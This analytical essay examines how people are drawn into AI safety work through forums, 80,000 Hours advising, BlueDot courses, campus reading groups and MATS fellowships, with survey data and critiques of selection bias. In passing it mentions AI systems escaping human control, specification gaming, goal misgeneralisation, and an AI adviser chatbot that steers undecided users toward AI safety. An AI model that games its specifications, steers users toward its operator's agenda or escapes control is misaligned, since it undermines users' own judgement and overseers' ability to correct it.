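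This filter selects for more than opinions about AI. Of the survey's respondents, 92% were recorded as male at birth and 58% worked or studied in computing. The essays suit people who like long abstract arguments in English and have the free time to read them. Difficulty also filters readers, since some who are confused presumably give up. The AI Alignment Forum's guide for beginners used to list *Embedded Agency* first, a series on how to model agents that are part of the world they reason about. One reader who followed the list in late 2021 found the series a confusing introduction, but kept going and later came to appreciate it.

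People who do stay don't always believe in AI risk beforehand. Kidd read the Harry Potter novel and LessWrong at school but didn't expect human-level AI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risks, convinced him to work on AI risk. Adam Kaufman, by contrast, thought from an early age that a superintelligent machine would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build one in his lifetime. He later changed his mind about the timing.

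People can stay on LessWrong without joining the AI safety field. In the 2024 survey, 47% of respondents did not consider themselves part of the AI alignment community, and 43% did not consider themselves effective altruists. The forum supplies AI safety with a pool of people who know its arguments, though many of them work in other fields.

### Whether the forums reward agreement

Critics of weighted voting say it pushes a group further in the direction it already leans. In *Revisiting the karma system*, a user complains that a strong vote worth five points, which they had after fewer than a dozen posts, gives far too much power over beginners. The user argues that the people with the most karma are the most active, and so probably the most committed effective altruists. A commenter in a discussion of strong votes objects that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders.

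Shared vocabulary may have a similar effect. LessWrong warns new users that others may quickly downvote them, probably for breaking a norm or ignoring "expected knowledge". This spares regulars from repeatedly answering the same beginner's objection. But a hurried voter can mistake an outsider who has read the essays and rejects their premises for one who hasn't read them. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a newcomer who believed he or she had found something relevant complains of gatekeeping after a ban. The complaint alone doesn't show whether the cause was closed-mindedness or a bad submission.

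*Vote power should scale with karma* defends the system on the grounds that karma is an imperfect but helpful sign of good judgement, and that heavy downvotes seldom bury good posts on relevant subjects. It concedes that the system could fail if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy. The writer also mentions having just used one strong upvote to keep a reasonable comment from a negative score. Both sides rely on anecdotes, and this one also supports the critics, since one strong downvote could have pushed the comment below zero.

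LessWrong introduced a two-vote system for comments, which the EA Forum later adopted. Users vote once on whether more people should see a comment and once on whether they agree with it, and only the first vote affects the writer's karma. Readers can therefore reward a good argument for a conclusion they think is wrong. This only partly protects writers from losing karma for unpopular views, because other readers can still use both votes to punish a conclusion.

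People on the forums do disagree sharply, sometimes with funders. Several commenters objected to Bergal's post urging people into recruitment work. One called most current alignment research useless and thought people in AI safety achieve more by helping others understand the danger. Another predicted that perhaps half of those who start in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and wanted recruiting beginners to be a lower priority. A third had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressured into AI work regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch.

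These critics were publicly contradicting a grantmaker whose team gave away over $150 million in 2025, which suggests that the forums don't enforce agreement on strategy. They may still enforce agreement on the risk itself, because the first two critics assumed that AI is dangerous and argued about what to do next. A reader who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to join such a thread, whatever the voting rules.

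### Newer channels

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the popular essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *AI 2027* (2025) describes how AI might escape human control within a few years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public. 80,000 Hours rewrote its career guide for a world with advanced AI and re-released it in May 2026. Benjamin Todd discussed the rewrite in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*.

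The audience has changed more than the writers and presenters have. Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*. Aric Floyd, who presents AI in Context's videos, came to the subject through effective altruism and left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was important. He took the large amount the organisers had spent on each guest as a sign that they thought it worthwhile for him to spend time on the question.

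No one knows how many people these works have led into AI safety research. The 2024 LessWrong survey came before *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so it could not measure their effect. LessWrong users ran another survey in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys* page listed no results for it as of June 2026. Bergal is keen to fund more such content but warns that a few pieces reach huge audiences while most reach hardly anyone.

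Video probably makes the first filter less selective. A recommendation system can show a film about AI risk to someone who would never open a long essay, and watching it takes less effort than reading the Sequences. But a viewer who wants to go further, as the invented student Ines did, soon reaches the same forums and long essays, and has to decide whether to keep reading.

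## Career advising

80,000 Hours offers free career advice to people who have read about AI risk and wonder what to do about it. It holds more than a thousand one-to-one calls a year, and a fifth of respondents to the funder's 2023 survey named it as a main influence. Far more people use its website, podcast, videos and job board without talking to its staff. It uses the website, podcast and videos mainly to explain why and how to work on AI, and the calls, job board and a headhunting service mainly to get people into jobs (80,000 Hours, 2025).

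### From the website to a call

80,000 Hours publishes a ranked list of the problems it considers most pressing, with "problem profiles" explaining why each one matters. Its career reviews cover particular kinds of work. The review of AI safety fieldbuilding opens with pros, cons and "key facts on fit", then discusses pay, how to enter the field and how the work can do harm. In its review of technical AI safety research, 80,000 Hours refers readers to the best arguments against treating AI as pressing, and invites those with machine learning experience to ask for a call. In 2024, 80,000 Hours counted 6.6 million visits to its site, released 45 podcast interviews and listed about 5,500 vacancies on its job board.

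Applying for a career advising call with 80,000 Hours takes about ten minutes. According to the organisation's *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, staff look for people who make social impact a main career goal, approach it analytically and could excel in a challenging job. Applicants should also know the basics of the career guide and be interested in the organisation's chosen problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". Staff advise newcomers to prepare with the guide, a podcast series on effective altruism, a free introductory course or a book such as *The Precipice* before applying. Anyone who has tried one of these and found that the ideas "resonated" may be ready to apply. People who reject the ideas after trying this material will probably not apply.

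Software reviews each application first. Staff based its criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 calls. When staff are highly confident that the software's decision matches their own judgement, the decision can take effect without anyone reading the application, though applicants can ask for another review. Successful applicants choose an adviser, send extra information and have a video call. Some advisers stay in touch afterwards. Staff often send unsuccessful applicants a free book or suggest someone else to talk to.

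Getting a call has become much harder. The first two columns of figures come from 80,000 Hours, and the last follows from them.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column is only a rough guide to the acceptance rate, since some people have more than one call. 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) reports that staff spoke to about half of applicants, more than the table implies for 2021. But the later fall in the rate is too large for differences in counting to explain. Applications grew tenfold in four years, and 80,000 Hours had too few advisers to keep up. It has also raised its standard for accepting applicants, which it says cut the number of calls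 by about 20%.

### What an adviser can change

According to *Open position*, a 2026 job advert from 80,000 Hours, advisers hold 10 to 12 calls a week and often aim to change how a person views a problem or what they could do about it. 80,000 Hours expects advisers to challenge people's assumptions and to decide during the call which introduction or objection is most likely to affect what the person does next.

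Some advisees need help choosing a problem, and staff tell undecided applicants that this is one of the most useful things to discuss. Others need confidence. *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*, Vaidehi's notes on a 2019 interview with an adviser, describes the typical advisee as early in their career, possibly underconfident and unsure what they want to do. Such a person may already accept the case for AI risk but still need to hear that they could work on it, much as Nanda needed to hear that he could try the field without being certain.

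Advisers also know of jobs and people that outsiders don't. Rosie Campbell says advising led directly to her job as assistant director of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Zac Kenton, now at DeepMind, says introductions to researchers played a big part in getting him an internship at MILA, an AI institute in Montreal, and that 80,000 Hours helped him win an effective altruist grant for research related to AI safety. 80,000 Hours chose both testimonials for its sign-up page, so they show advising at its best.

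The organisation has made small grants to people who needed money to change careers, and new advisers may help assess these grants. So some recruits could get their first grant from the people who advised them to enter the field.

### How employers find candidates

80,000 Hours also passes people's details to employers. Its census of people interested in reducing AI risk required only a name, an email address and a CV or LinkedIn page. 80,000 Hours offered to share the answers with over 100 potential employers and co-founders. Staff would share them only with people they thought were making a positive contribution, which included some safety teams at large AI companies but excluded jobs in making AI more capable. In 2026 the organisation moved the census to a user portal, where people can also get job recommendations and track their applications.

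The headhunting team at the network's largest advising service works from a database of more than 16,000 candidates. Hiring managers describe the person they want, an AI system produces a list and a headhunter refines it. De Santis, who coordinated a 2026 recruitment post for the organisation, reports that the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter and has placed more than 40 people since 2025. She adds that about half of the people hired for these jobs had never been in the database, though they may have known the network in other ways.

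*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey by Barnes and Benjamin Todd of people running leading organisations in the field. The employers had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. They strongly advised applicants to publish their work, including blog posts and comments, because employers need evidence that a person is able, energetic and reasonable.

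These answers fit poorly with what most trainees are preparing for, since research fellows far outnumber other fellows. But the answers don't show how many jobs are open, because an employer may struggle for a year to find a Mandarin speaker and need only one.

### How the priorities moved towards AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years by March 2025, when its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced a narrower focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), called it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030. Staff also argued that people could influence the technology more easily before laws and norms had settled.

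Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so the website and podcast had to change more. In 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), staff promised to keep the old articles online but expected to publish no new ones on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. They would do "little to no investigation" of careers in other areas. The job board would still carry other jobs, but with a higher bar for inclusion. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) considered the dangers of advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It included extreme concentration of power, AI-enabled biological risks and AI systems that seek power for themselves among these dangers.

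In January 2026, staff changed their AGI timeline from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". They explained that they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they did not put the probability of either above 50%. They kept their strategy, which they had always called a bet.

A person with no view on AI risk can still get advice. Staff encourage people to apply even if they don't know which problem to work on, and say that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. But they think their advice helps most when people are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. Anyone comparing AI with global poverty will find more up-to-date articles on AI, and the adviser will probably know AI best too.

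80,000 Hours also runs an AI adviser, a chatbot that anyone can use without applying. JP Addison, who works on it, has found that it will help users look for jobs in animal welfare if that is what they want. If users ask which cause to put first, it will discuss the question but still raise AI safety, which nudges undecided users towards the organisation's own ranking of causes.

### How 80,000 Hours evaluates its advice

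Most of the evidence is self-reported. In its first impact survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users to be "brutally honest" about whether the organisation had caused them to significantly change their career plans. Sixty-six said yes and 139 said no. Staff then judged which changes were significant, and warned that their judgement could be biased.

80,000 Hours later tried to score each career change. Staff estimated how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would now do, then assigned it 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. Changes for the worse could receive negative scores. One change in the top category counted as much as a thousand in the lowest, so a few uncertain estimates could determine most of the total.

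For its 2022 user survey, the organisation used a simpler test. Of the 1,021 respondents who said it had increased their impact, staff counted 266 who had taken a different job or course of study and who estimated at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. This threshold is low enough that, if all 266 estimated exactly 30% and were right, the organisation would have caused only about 80 of the changes.

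Several programmes can also take credit for the same person. In the 2022 survey, 80,000 Hours found that 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans too. Adding up each organisation's successes would therefore count many careers twice.

80,000 Hours now reports on its sign-up page that 95% of advisees would recommend the service and that 76% changed their plans to something with more impact. In 2024 advisees rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. Advisees who enjoyed their call may be more willing to answer, and they learned partly from 80,000 Hours which careers have "higher impact". Someone who leaves medicine for AI safety may report an improvement because she has accepted the organisation's ranking of careers. Staff also acknowledged framing their review of 2023 to mid-2025 more positively than usual, because it was short and problems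 are harder to write about clearly.

80,000 Hours has since replaced its long reviews with updates every six months. As of September 2026, the newest on its *Organisational reviews* page was *Half-year update*, which covered the second half of 2025. For that update, staff evaluated the job board by surveying 91 organisations that recruit through it, and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied 20.8% of top candidates, though the number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024.

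Asking employers avoids relying on a grateful advisee's memory, but a successful candidate might have found the vacancy elsewhere. The headhunting team uses a stricter test, counting only hires whom the employer wasn't already considering and who hadn't applied by another route. It counted 15 in the first half of 2025. This is good evidence that headhunting filled those jobs, though some of the 15 people may have been about to take similar jobs elsewhere in AI safety.

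80,000 Hours turns away thousands of applicants for its advising calls each year, so it could test the calls more fairly by following both applicants who narrowly got one and those who narrowly missed out. Outside AI safety, Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a study that tested similar one-hour calls by following people over time. A parallel study covered a nine-week online course, which the organisation guessed was slightly more cost-effective than the calls.

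### Advisers with a different intake

Successif specialises in advising mid-career and senior professionals. Its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* reports over 400 sessions with more than 200 of them. It gives one-to-one advice mainly to people in its AI programme and may refer others elsewhere. Its clients have skills and contacts that students lack, and Successif expects them to mentor younger colleagues later.

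Successif also researches which jobs the field will need, but it withholds some of its findings because, it says, it doesn't want to help people who aren't motivated by impact get those jobs. Its advising therefore selects people by motive as well as ability, since an engineer who just finds the work interesting could miss an opening that a committed applicant hears about.

Probably Good advises people with a much wider range of interests, and aims to help them have more impact according to their own values. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) invited applicants from all cause areas and career stages. Probably Good sometimes refers people to specialists, so someone who decides to work on AI may end up talking to an organisation with a narrower focus.

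Probably Good (2026) reports in *We grew ~10x last year* that it held more than 500 calls and recorded over 85 moves into impactful careers in about a year and a half, after a large grant from Coefficient Giving. The count of moves includes every cause and all of its services. To estimate its own effect, it asks people how likely they were to change careers without its help and considers what else it knows about them, a method it calls "very much a work in progress". Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, and its support for such broad advice suggests that its grants don't require advisers to put AI first.

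### Whether the advice is persuasion

A student who asks which problem to work on may expect a neutral comparison. One critic of 80,000 Hours' 2025 shift toward AI said the organization was in effect declaring the analysis finished and would now discuss only what to do about AI. Koehler, who works there, answered that people trying to do good have always had to choose some more immediate goal. Other users of the EA Forum wanted the AI work to have a separate name, so that people who trusted 80,000 Hours as a broad guide wouldn't misunderstand what they were getting.

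Defenders point out that the ranking is public and that applicants know about it before they ask for a call. Binksmith, another staff member, hopes an explicit focus will make the organisation's views clearer. One forum user preferred the blunt announcement to introductory material that presents several causes while steering readers towards AI.

Advisers' openness about their opinions is a good answer to a charge of deception, but they can still persuade people who know those opinions in advance. Selection is a better reason to doubt that the calls themselves convert many people. Most applicants have read the material and liked it, and staff favour those already interested in AI risk. Much of the agreement that advisers hear on calls probably predates the application, though some of it may have come from the organisation's own articles and videos.

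The defence is weaker for people who never applied. 80,000 Hours now offers calls to talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety, some of whom may know little about how it ranks problems. It also has a sign-up page titled *Talk through what's happening in AI*. Visitors see the topic at once, but they may not learn that the organisation ranks AI above poverty or pandemics.

80,000 Hours argues that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, so they keep following only the good suggestions. This argument is more convincing for advice about jobs than for claims about risks. Someone who hates programming will soon find out that engineering was a poor suggestion, but a newcomer has no comparable way to check an estimate of the chance of extinction.

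The ranking also partly depends on the views of people it helps to recruit. In 2025, 80,000 Hours reordered it to match the views of researchers who work on global catastrophic risks, some of whom had followed 80,000 Hours' advice about what to work on.

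## Reading groups and introductory courses

University groups have far more opportunity than career advisers to change what people believe. An adviser has about an hour to talk with someone, while the organiser of a reading group has two hours a week for two months or more, often over dinner, and can message anyone who stops coming. A quarter of respondents to the funder's 2023 survey named university groups as a main influence. But students choose whether to join and whether to stay, so if everyone attending at the end of term is worried about AI, the group may have persuaded them, or the students who weren't worried may have left.

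### How a campus group works

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) began in spring 2022, after a semester in which students handed out *The Precipice*, ran reading groups on existential risk and held weekly dinners. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the founders then wrote individually to people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. Within three months the group had more than 15 active members, almost all seriously considering careers in AI safety. This is weak evidence that the group persuaded them, since members had to be considering a career in alignment to join.

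Meetings ran from 5:30 to 7:30 on Mondays. Members ate, read the week's text silently for about an hour, and then discussed it. Because they read during the meeting, there was no homework to keep busy students away, and everyone had done the reading. The texts included forum posts and interpretability research from Anthropic and Redwood Research. Before most meetings, one founder messaged most of the members, especially those who seemed likely to skip.

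That autumn HAIST and its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), opened an introductory programme. They advertised on mailing lists for advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. The organisers presented alignment more as an interesting technical problem than as a way to do good, an approach that *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) recommends to other groups. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending near the end of term. MIT's programme lost more of its students, perhaps because it started later and had no office.

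Each group had a facilitator. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* mentions a guide that gave facilitators discussion times, points to raise and readings to cut if the group ran late. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. The organisers thought this improved the teaching and made the programme more credible. It also meant that a newcomer who doubted an argument usually had to discuss it with someone who had chosen to work on the problem.

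The two groups held two retreats that term, attended by 85 people in all. Guests came from Redwood, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, among others, and several students at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. Organisers also introduced professionals to the participants who best combined interest and technical skill. A student could therefore meet someone from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, within three months of her first reading.

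Adam Kaufman, a Redwood researcher, made most of his close friends in the Harvard reading group. He told Bergal, for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, that he probably owes his job to talking with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, in a hot tub at a retreat. Kaufman then applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood and took time off university to stay. He imagines that without the group he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do.

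Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before HAIST existed. Someone gave him *The Precipice*, and he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He went on to a long workshop in California and to REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp, and later directed HAIST. He now works on alignment at OpenAI. Wu gives much of the credit to students in the group who "made sure to bump me to apply to things". Neither he nor Kaufman singles out a weekly reading that changed his mind. Both mostly remember people, and both were the kind of promising student organisers gave extra attention to.

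The format has changed little. The Harvard group, now the AI Safety Student Team, has received over a hundred applications a semester for its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* and accepted around half. MAIA took applications until 23 September 2026 for an eight-week group with no work outside the meetings. For a joint Harvard and MIT workshop in April 2025, CAIAC, another student group, lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and METR, which measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's speaker, Sam Marks, had organised the Harvard and MIT introductory programme in 2022.

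### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

HAIST and MAIA took their reading list from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that began at the University of Cambridge. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum. According to the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, the course grew out of reading groups that a handful of people at Cambridge started in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and found no courses. They set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to run the course.

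In 2021 the course had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. After an introduction to machine learning, groups of about five met online for 90 minutes a week for seven weeks, with roughly two hours of reading before each meeting. Participants could then spend four weeks on a project. Harvard's version covered much of the same material. Its students especially liked the sessions on interpretability, specification gaming (an AI system follows its instructions literally but doesn't do what was intended) and goal misgeneralisation (a system that behaved well in training pursues the wrong goal in a new situation).

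Many facilitators were recent participants. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes taking the course in 2021 and being offered paid work as a facilitator in each of the next two years. In 2022 BlueDot still had to send last-minute messages to people in its network to find enough facilitators. By 2024 it had hired teaching fellows, who each led five to ten groups and had to run a mock discussion before they got the job.

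BlueDot's early application filter was loose, accepting 342 of 450 applicants in 2022. Software now checks applications against set criteria. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that the process tends to favour the participants whom facilitators later single out as strong. Staff admit that facilitators' praise and good attendance are both poor measures of what someone goes on to achieve.

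Staff had no reliable record of attendance in 2022. They later began tracking it and disbanding groups with low attendance, so that keen participants would be grouped with others who were keen. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in the March course.

BlueDot counts nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety jobs, about 14% of the more than 7,000 people its courses have reached, according to 80,000 Hours. That is much lower than the 36% for the 2022 cohort, discussed below. Recent graduates have had less time to find work, and BlueDot's own figure of 7,000 includes people it trained in biosecurity. The early cohorts may also have contained more people already determined to enter the field. BlueDot now gives grants for career changes too, so it may also be a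 graduate's first funder.

### How many people the 2022 course brought into the field

*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) is the one detailed study BlueDot has published of what happened to its students. Staff reviewed the experience and career plans that the 342 accepted applicants had described on their application forms. In 2024 they searched for each person's LinkedIn page, personal website and blog posts, and sent out a survey. They found 123 people working roughly full time on AI safety. BlueDot reports this as 37% of the cohort, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

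| Position when applying in 2022 | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 5% |
| Planned to enter the field, and later did | 85 | 25% |
| Had no interest in such a career, but later entered | 20 | 6% |
| Not working on AI safety in 2024 | 219 | 64% |

The first row assumes, as BlueDot's arithmetic does, that all 18 people who were already in the field stayed.

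The 20 people in the third row had either planned a different career or done no career planning. BlueDot Impact compared those plans with what they did afterwards, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course. At the end of the study, BlueDot says this of all 20. By that count, the course accounts for 16% of the 123 people in the field, or 19% of the 105 who entered after applying. The other 85 of the 105 had already planned to go into AI safety. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

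At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

Twenty could be too high. All of these people had applied for a course on AI alignment, so they already had some interest in the subject, whatever they wrote about their careers. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and the news coverage might have led some of them to AI safety even without the course. A later fellowship may have influenced others more than the course did. BlueDot was also evaluating its own course, partly from a survey two years later, answered by people who liked the course enough to respond.

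It could also be too low. Applicants to an AI safety course have a reason to say they plan to work in AI safety, so the 85 may include people with only a vague interest who would otherwise have taken ordinary software jobs. BlueDot itself describes their plans as tentative. Staff may also have missed graduates who do relevant work that doesn't appear online.

Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, has since argued that organisers can never know which steps people took because of a course, as those who sign up are already interested. BlueDot could still get a better estimate than it has by searching online in the same way for the 108 applicants it turned down in 2022. The two groups would differ, because BlueDot presumably accepted the stronger candidates, but if a quarter of the rejected applicants had also found work in AI safety, the course would look much less important.

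80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot made each of its nearly 1,000 graduates who work in the field about 10% more likely to join it, which would amount to nearly 100 additional careers. BlueDot's study makes that assumption look reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect for the later and much larger cohorts.

Most of the 2022 entrants already wanted to work in AI safety before they started the course. The wider network may still have persuaded them earlier, through a forum, a friend or an 80,000 Hours article.

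### Before-and-after measurements

Careers are only an indirect sign of belief. A course could measure belief directly by asking participants the same question at the start and end, but very few organisers have published such results. The organisers of the Alignment Jams, which are short research hackathons, surveyed attitudes to AI safety before and after two events. They also asked 70 people which arguments about AI risk had convinced them. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, they offered to share the data privately but gave no results.

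HAIST asked its participants how seriously they were considering a career in AI safety, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.7 before the programme and 7.4 after it. The organisers warn that part of the rise probably came from selection, because about 40% of participants dropped out, and only 45% answered the first survey and 65% the second.

Suppose 100 students enrol, 60 stay to the end, and about 39 of them answer the final survey. The final average then leaves out 61 students, including about 21 who finished the course. If those 61 had started at an average of 3, and the other 39 had been at 7.4 all along, the average would have risen by the same amount without any student changing their mind. Dropouts alone are a less plausible explanation, because they would have had to start at an average of about 0.7, which is hard to believe of people who sign up for such a course. The rise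 probably reflects both missing students and changed minds, and matching each student's two answers would have shown how much each contributed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched people's answers from before and after, though for one evening rather than a course. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In an anonymous poll before and after the event, the same 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

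The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from wide bands and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The 15 who had heard little about the subject moved most. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

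So a talk can shift newcomers' views, at least for the few minutes between the end of the discussion and the second poll. Some may have felt they ought to agree, and the speaker co-wrote the results. But who chose to attend mattered much more than the talk. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The comparison is rough, because the audience included only four undergraduates and opinion may have changed in two years.

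Judging by their estimates before the talk, newcomers who knew little about the arguments were also about as worried, on average, as experts who knew them well. If reading groups attract similar newcomers, many of their members will be worried about AI before they start reading.

### A participant whom the arguments left unsure

One data scientist in Finland took AGI Safety Fundamentals because she couldn't settle her opinion on AI risk. She was well qualified for the field, with a master's degree in computer science and several years of paid work in machine learning, and she helped organise the country's effective altruism group. *Superintelligence* had made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about AI systems built by aliens in other universes. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* more credible, but the danger still seemed far removed from any method she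 knew.

When she asked friends what they had read before they were convinced, they usually said they had always thought AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason. On the course, she asked for a group with at least one person from industry but didn't get one. The readings seemed to her either trivially true or irrelevant. After meetings, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything.

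She eventually realised that she had been playing someone else in the discussions, a person who used the right slang, called AI safety something "we" should work on and made easy comparisons between machines and animals. Her own doubts remained because she kept them out of the discussion. She was also afraid of finding that AI risk didn't matter, because that would mean a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question of AI risk, and they said yes.

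The course taught her to explain why a very capable system wouldn't pick up human values by itself, and she rejected a reassuring passage on the subject in an online course from her own university. But she finished without a view on how important the risk was.

Alumni data would miss almost all of this. A count like BlueDot's would group her with people who agreed with every reading but couldn't find a job, since none of them work on AI safety. On a last-day questionnaire, she might have given the opinions she was pretending to hold. The roughly 70 students who left the Harvard and MIT groups in one term would not have been there to answer it. Some presumably had too much coursework, and others may have thought the arguments were bad.

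She also looked for participants who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety. Three answered, and all said that *Superintelligence*, a book that had repelled her, had influenced them deeply. Anyone who surveys people in the field will mostly hear from readers whom the book attracted, as it did these three.

### Reading lists and deference

Organisers choose the texts, and most organisers already think AI is dangerous. Campus groups copied Ngo's curriculum, so one researcher's selection became the introduction for students in several cities. The students discussed the readings with facilitators who knew far more than they did. A student in that position may agree with an argument because it is good or because a doctoral student she admires thinks so.

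An organiser at the University of Southern California, commenting on the Harvard update, said that a sizeable share of the group's members were still not convinced that AI posed an existential risk this century. The organiser therefore planned to add more discussion of that risk to the curriculum. The organiser treated disagreement as a gap in the teaching and did not plan to include any text by a critic. The comment also shows that unconvinced students do stay in these groups. They had preferred material that put less emphasis on extinction, namely another course's coding exercises and published papers on machine learning.

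Harvard's organisers wanted a group that people could join for different reasons, and deliberately gave more time to research papers than to general talk of catastrophe. Each week they watched how the first groups responded to a text, and replaced it for the later groups if students had responded poorly. They also held a debate on whether research into training AI systems with human feedback, a standard safety method, does more harm than good. Such a debate lets students disagree about strategy, but it doesn't test the premise that there is a danger.

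Ngo replied in a comment on the Finnish participant's online account of her experience. He found neither *Superintelligence* nor *Human Compatible* very persuasive himself, and he guessed that she remained unconvinced largely because she was being unusually rigorous. She had complained that the curriculum described an AI system as "deceiving" its human evaluators when they had simply misjudged what they saw. He rewrote the passage to describe behaviour that misled the evaluators, and added that current systems probably couldn't deceive anyone deliberately. He also planned simpler material with less jargon.

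Newcomers also hear that they shouldn't defer at all. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda recalls people telling him to form his own view of the problem and not to work on it merely because smarter people cared about it. He found this so stressful that he almost didn't enter the field. The advice discourages blind agreement, but beginners who take it too seriously may leave before they have learned enough to have a view. By contrast, one participant in AGI Safety Fundamentals came away more confident about questioning people who knew more and better able to tell when prominent researchers disagreed.

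BlueDot's later changes to its course could increase or reduce deference. The 2022 course, which listed motivating people to work in the field among its objectives, gave facilitators a fixed list of readings and a few open-ended prompts. By 2024 the course had a "coherent" narrative, exercises before each session and activities that steered discussion towards set learning objectives. These changes make the argument easier to understand, but they probably leave participants less time to dispute its first premise.

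## Mentorship fellowships and how they choose

Students who finish a reading group may understand the arguments about AI risk but have no research to show an employer. Mentorship fellowships such as MATS help them produce some, but are much harder to get into than courses. MATS accepted about one in eighteen applicants for summer 2026, while the course provider BlueDot accepted about three quarters in 2022. If fellows agree with one another about AI risk, the way programmes chose them may be part of the reason.

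### What a fellowship supplies

MATS offers its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (MATS, 2026). Fellows work for ten weeks in Berkeley or London, each with a mentor and a staff research manager who helps keep the project on track. More than 80% of fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month. A fellow with a twelve-month extension can therefore live on MATS's money for over a year before she asks a foundation for a grant.

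A mentor's reference may be worth more to a fellow than the money. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people the field needed. They gave most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a researcher they trusted. They learned little from ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Most organisations have few senior people to supervise beginners, so they want to hire people who can already work alone. A fellowship gives a mentor months to find out who can. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, but its 2025 survey of former fellows gives it some support, since 21 credited a reference from their mentor.

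Fellows also get a desk near people who already work in the field. Ryan Kidd told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that people in the shared offices in Berkeley and London hear a lot that nobody publishes, partly because some researchers think their honest opinions would look bad in public. A fellow could therefore change her mind about AI risk because of conversations outside the programme's curriculum.

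Other fellowships offer different parts of this package.

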